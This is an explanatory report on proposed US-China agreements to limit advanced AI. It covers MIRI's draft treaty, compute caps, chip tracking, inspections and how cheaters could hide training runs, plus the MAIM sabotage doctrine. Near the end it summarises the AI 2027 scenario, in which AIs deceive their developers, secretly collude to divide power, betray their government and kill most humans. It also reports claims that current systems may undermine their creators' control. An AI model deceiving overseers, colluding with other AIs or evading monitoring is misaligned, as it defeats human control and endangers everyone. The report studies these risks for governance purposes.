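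By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the participants believed that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for red lines that countries could verify, and for an international body to coordinate the checks.

The London meeting in April 2026 focused instead on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). The London signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and warned that biological misuse would follow soon after. The full statement appears in Tsinghua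 University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The London signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model above a threshold would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They wanted a "legal compact" to make this compulsory, but did not say whether it would be international. They also asked for identity checks on users of the most dangerous models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

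They reported that some AI systems could already carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and that AI was outperforming PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. If so, existing models may have crossed the Beijing red lines on cyberattacks and weapons. The London statement does not discuss this possibility or mention the red lines.

The new focus is easier for the two governments to accept, since neither wants terrorists to have these tools. Controls on access would also pass Senator Banks's test, because they would protect Americans even if China cheated. But a government could follow every London recommendation and still build superintelligence for itself. The statement mentions loss of control only as a risk that may come later.

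IDAIS is one of several Track II dialogues on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run another, on AI and national security, since 2019. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several university institutes held a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crises. Singapore convenes a related scientific exchange, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). Such meetings can influence a government without producing a treaty. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) cite the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems.

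### MIRI's draft treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt on the grounds that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers or be sure how it will behave in a new situation. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of doing something else, and humanity would not get a second attempt to build one safely.

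Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their case does not depend on the book's near-certainty. MIRI published a shorter account, *Summary*, in May 2026.

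The draft has fifteen articles. Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so, or to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. In practice, the ban depends on these numbers:

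| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with advance notice, monitoring and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

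Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴. The rules would affect few hobbyists but every leading AI company. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the cap.

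Article III puts the treaty under an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Article IV sets the training rules and lets the technical body make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. Articles V to VII cover the location, production and use of chips.

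Article VIII restricts research. It covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training AI across scattered computers outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

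Article IX makes each government enforce the research limits at home, and Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and enforcement. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense. Article XIV provides for amendments and a review every three years, and Article XV requires a year's notice of withdrawal.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI models, including versions of ChatGPT released before the treaty. Companies could keep their chips and buy new ones under supervision. Researchers could still develop specialised AI for drug discovery, medical diagnosis or climate modelling, provided it did not advance general capabilities.

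The draft deals with AI that writes its successor more simply than the Beijing statement does, by applying the same rules whether a human or an AI writes the code. The project is illegal if training the successor would take more than 10²⁴ operations. Below that limit, inspectors must check that it uses only approved methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find it much harder to detect an existing AI doing the banned research itself than to detect a training run, but in August 2025 they did not think existing systems were obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement already looks out of date, because eight months later the London signatories described systems that finished in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks.

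The limits on chip research would also affect the two countries differently, because a freeze on better designs and manufacturing methods could make China's lag in hardware permanent. In return, the draft would let members buy AI chips and, under tighter controls, the machines that make them. That would require Washington to relax export controls it has so far refused to discuss in the AI talks. Either government seems unlikely to accept its half of this bargain without the other half.

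### Is the ban too broad?

The draft would outlaw much AI that nobody considers dangerous, possibly for decades, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect a model to be a threat. They accept that the treaty would deprive society of useful technology and hurt companies and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers.

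Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a cap close to the danger level might be too high. They would also restrict research, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. AI could therefore keep improving under a cap on compute alone. The halt might need to last decades because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and leaders could end it sooner. Supporters also argue that power could be abused, because a superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control.

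This is a good argument for a wide margin of safety, but it justifies a treaty that requires such large sacrifices only if the risk is as high as MIRI believes and milder measures would fail. Amodei's proposal to slow AI development without stopping it rests on a different judgement about what would be enough. Scher and colleagues recognise that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

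MIRI therefore suggests working toward limits in stages. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these two stages. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the published texts don't include a promise about infrastructure or a duty to announce training runs.

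### Who would have to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A bilateral treaty would therefore delay development, but a lasting halt would have to include almost every country able to build advanced AI.

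MIRI proposes starting with the United States and China and using their combined influence to bring in other countries. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a separate state in a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons, in which Taiwan follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits inspectors without being a member.

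In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked all governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits with strong enforcement. The call included examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. With less than four weeks left, governments have not concluded such an agreement.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Hinton were among the signatories. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, but no threshold that a government could enforce in the meantime. In 2023 the same institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but developers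 continued their research, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes.

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can impose rules. China supports both bodies. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025) ties Beijing's proposals to existing UN agreements. The Trump administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

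China's Premier Li Qiang also announced plans in July 2025 for a global AI cooperation organisation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI and coordinate governance. They do not include limiting advanced AI, and Concordia AI found few details at the time. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended the following year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). An organisation built around such partners might help China's diplomacy, but it would not bind the United States.

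Britain's proposal would at least bring the United States and China into the same talks. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control, which could become a red line if they defined it. As announced, the compact sounds closer to a political statement than a treaty.

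A bilateral deal and a wider forum can work together. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation committee in Geneva, and other countries negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature the next year. It now has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The treaty has remained in force despite those failures, but if MIRI is right about the danger, a single failure would be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

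## How compliance could be checked and cheating answered

A government that joined a treaty limiting AI would want to know whether the other side's declared projects followed the rules and whether it was hiding any others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem this way. Most verification proposals start with AI chips.

Unlike algorithms and trained models, which anyone with access can copy, chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and very few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI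 chips in the world. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, the chips usually used as the unit of comparison, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose that a developer wants to exceed the cap of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. The time needed depends on how many chips share the work:

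| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy the site is to find from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Mostly detectable, unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 290 days | Fits in a shipping container |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. A cheater could finish sooner than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would need only 12 days if they used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise.

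### Chip registers

Under Article V of the draft, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, including its location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production would halt at any plant they could not monitor.

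Comparing the register with manufacturers' sales records would reveal chips that were sold but never declared. This would work less well for chips that disappeared before the treaty began. Epoch AI was able to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

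Monitoring new chip production is feasible today because there are so few factories, though China would have to let monitors into its own growing chip industry. Chips whose location is unknown are a harder problem, because a million of them could fill a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips each.

### Satellites and electricity records

Each country can use satellites to look for hidden clusters without the other's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, but the equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

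Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, but cryptocurrency mines and metal smelters also draw steady power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a government might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellites can already detect large, unconcealed sites, but they cannot show what the chips are computing, and they would probably miss the 1,000-chip cluster that could break MIRI's limit in a month.

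### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips, check seals and question staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances and exits as highly feasible within two years. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar at missile factories under the INF Treaty.

Inspections of declared sites would not find a secret one, so Article X of MIRI's draft adds challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

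Secrecy is another obstacle. Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed Cold War arms control, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. He suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment.

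American companies hesitate to reveal their work even to American evaluators. When the non-profit METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. It would presumably be even more reluctant to show it to Chinese inspectors.

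### Devices that report what chips are doing

Monitors would need to tell banned training from permitted inference (running a finished model). They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since training usually needs much faster connections than inference.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it in those tests. Researchers have begun to study cases where training is hidden. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes 59 training jobs disguised as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 to look for training hidden among declared inference.

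The two governments would also have to trust the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both could check, but the design is still schematic. H100s already count their own operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and a chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. According to Ansari, a secure meter built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more to deploy widely.

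Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around monitoring devices, inside or outside the chip, until this research is much more advanced. MIRI's draft has a cruder solution for the meantime. If monitors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. This is technically possible now, but it could shut down commercial services that millions of people use.

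### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may report it even if no satellite or sensor can detect it. They can also expose banned research, which might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Their draft agreement would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

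Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but do not know how well the programmes would work. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project to a body that shares its information with Washington would take an enormous risk, even if the treaty promised protection. As AI does more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people, leaving fewer who could expose it.

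### What happens when algorithms improve

Better algorithms steadily weaken a compute threshold by reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in three years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 20 months to reach that capability today and about three days in 2029. If efficiency instead tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same reduction would take nearly five years.

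Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on loss curves that Anthropic published, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

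By those figures, two proposed treaties listed by Koopmanschap and Barten would not have stopped most of the 2026 Claude models. Both would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, though they would require a licence above 10²⁵. MIRI's much lower limit would probably have prohibited those models.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it could restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft does, and lower its thresholds as algorithms improve. Lower thresholds alone would soon stop working. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²¹ operations within three years to offset the gain. Sixteen chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in just over a week. The treaty would therefore depend on slowing the research, which is harder to observe than a data centre.

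Limits on chips might slow algorithmic progress as well as large training runs, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Each year of delay before a treaty took effect would leave more algorithmic knowledge for a cheater to use.

A treaty could also limit a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute does not rise. But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the limit would not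 help them find a secret project.

### Breakout

Breakout means leaving an agreement or cheating on it, and gaining a decisive lead before the other side can respond. Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty because he fears this could happen within months.

A country could break out of the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre and starting to train. With 100,000 chips, it would pass MIRI's limit in seven hours and reach 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so neither period is a reliable estimate of the time available to respond.

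Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they would keep the chips because existing AI is useful. Their draft would instead require a departing country to give up or disable its large clusters during its year of notice, though a government determined to build superintelligence could refuse. As alternatives, they mention giving each country switches that can permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important clusters to third countries.

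Under the draft's ordinary procedure for disputes, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

Article XII therefore lets a member act alone. The member should try measures such as sanctions first, unless the threat is too urgent. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but it seems unlikely that either Washington or Beijing would keep that promise after a missile strike on its own territory.

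### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race even without a treaty. A country that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and it puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Other powers therefore have good reason to disrupt the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

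Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country could begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. They think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and data centres are easy to damage.

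The threat of sabotage can deter only if each side can notice a dangerous project in time, is able to stop it and convinces the other that it would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain what they would do at each stage, so that a limited act of sabotage does not start a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and using inspections to reduce mistakes.

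Critics doubt that governments could meet these conditions. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to notice, and that aggressive spying could itself cause a crisis. Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 illustrate his first point. According to 机器之心, the company revealed three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them markedly more capable than its best public one. The public had not known about these models, though foreign intelligence services may have.

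RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM would require leaders to strike first, on uncertain evidence, at a project that may be harmless. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, argued that the threat would need clearer red lines, set well before the point of danger.

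In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work without perfect information. They argued that a project to automate AI research would be difficult to hide from a capable intelligence service because it would need large amounts of compute and many employees. They also argued that governments could make their red lines clearer by talking to each other. These arguments are reasonable for a huge project today, but they become weaker as algorithms improve and the necessary clusters shrink.

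MAIM looks more useful as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess which of its rival's projects is a bid for dominance. A treaty could set that limit, and inspections could provide better evidence that someone had crossed it. MIRI's draft treaty would also make sabotage easier, because it would gather chips in declared places. Without a treaty, the threat of sabotage might encourage both countries to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make sabotage harder.

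### AI 2027: when AIs negotiate the treaty

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, imagines a US-China deal made after superintelligence exists. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best AI may be deceiving it, and the story then splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its next system, Agent-5, gains the trust of the US government and negotiates a peace agreement with its Chinese counterpart. The two countries agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which runs on purpose-built hardware. But the two negotiating AIs serve neither country and have used the treaty to divide power between themselves. The AIs later kill nearly all humans.

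In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to older designs whose reasoning humans can read. It eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company executives and US officials. The American and Chinese leaders meet at a summit while Safer-4 and China's DeepCent-2 work out the details. Both countries convert their factories to make tamper-evident chips that can run only AI that complies with the treaty, and these gradually replace all the old chips. But DeepCent-2 acts in its own interest and secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources of space. The Chinese government later falls after its own AI sabotages its attempt to suppress protests.

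In the second ending, the chips work as intended, but China still loses everything it signed the treaty to protect. Tamper-evident hardware can show that a computer is running the approved AI, but not whose interests that AI serves. An AI-enforced treaty is therefore only as trustworthy as the AIs, and both governments would have to learn to control superintelligence before they could rely on it to police the treaty. Seals, cameras and switched-off chips are much less sophisticated, but human inspectors can understand them.

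Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenario as a forecast and do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. They have changed their dates several times. Even when they published the scenario, some of them expected the main events to come later than 2027. In December 2025, their new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous one had. They shortened their forecasts again in April 2026, after faster progress than they had expected. Ansari estimates that secure meters inside AI chips would not be in wide use until between late 2031 and 2034, even if work had begun in earnest in April 2026.
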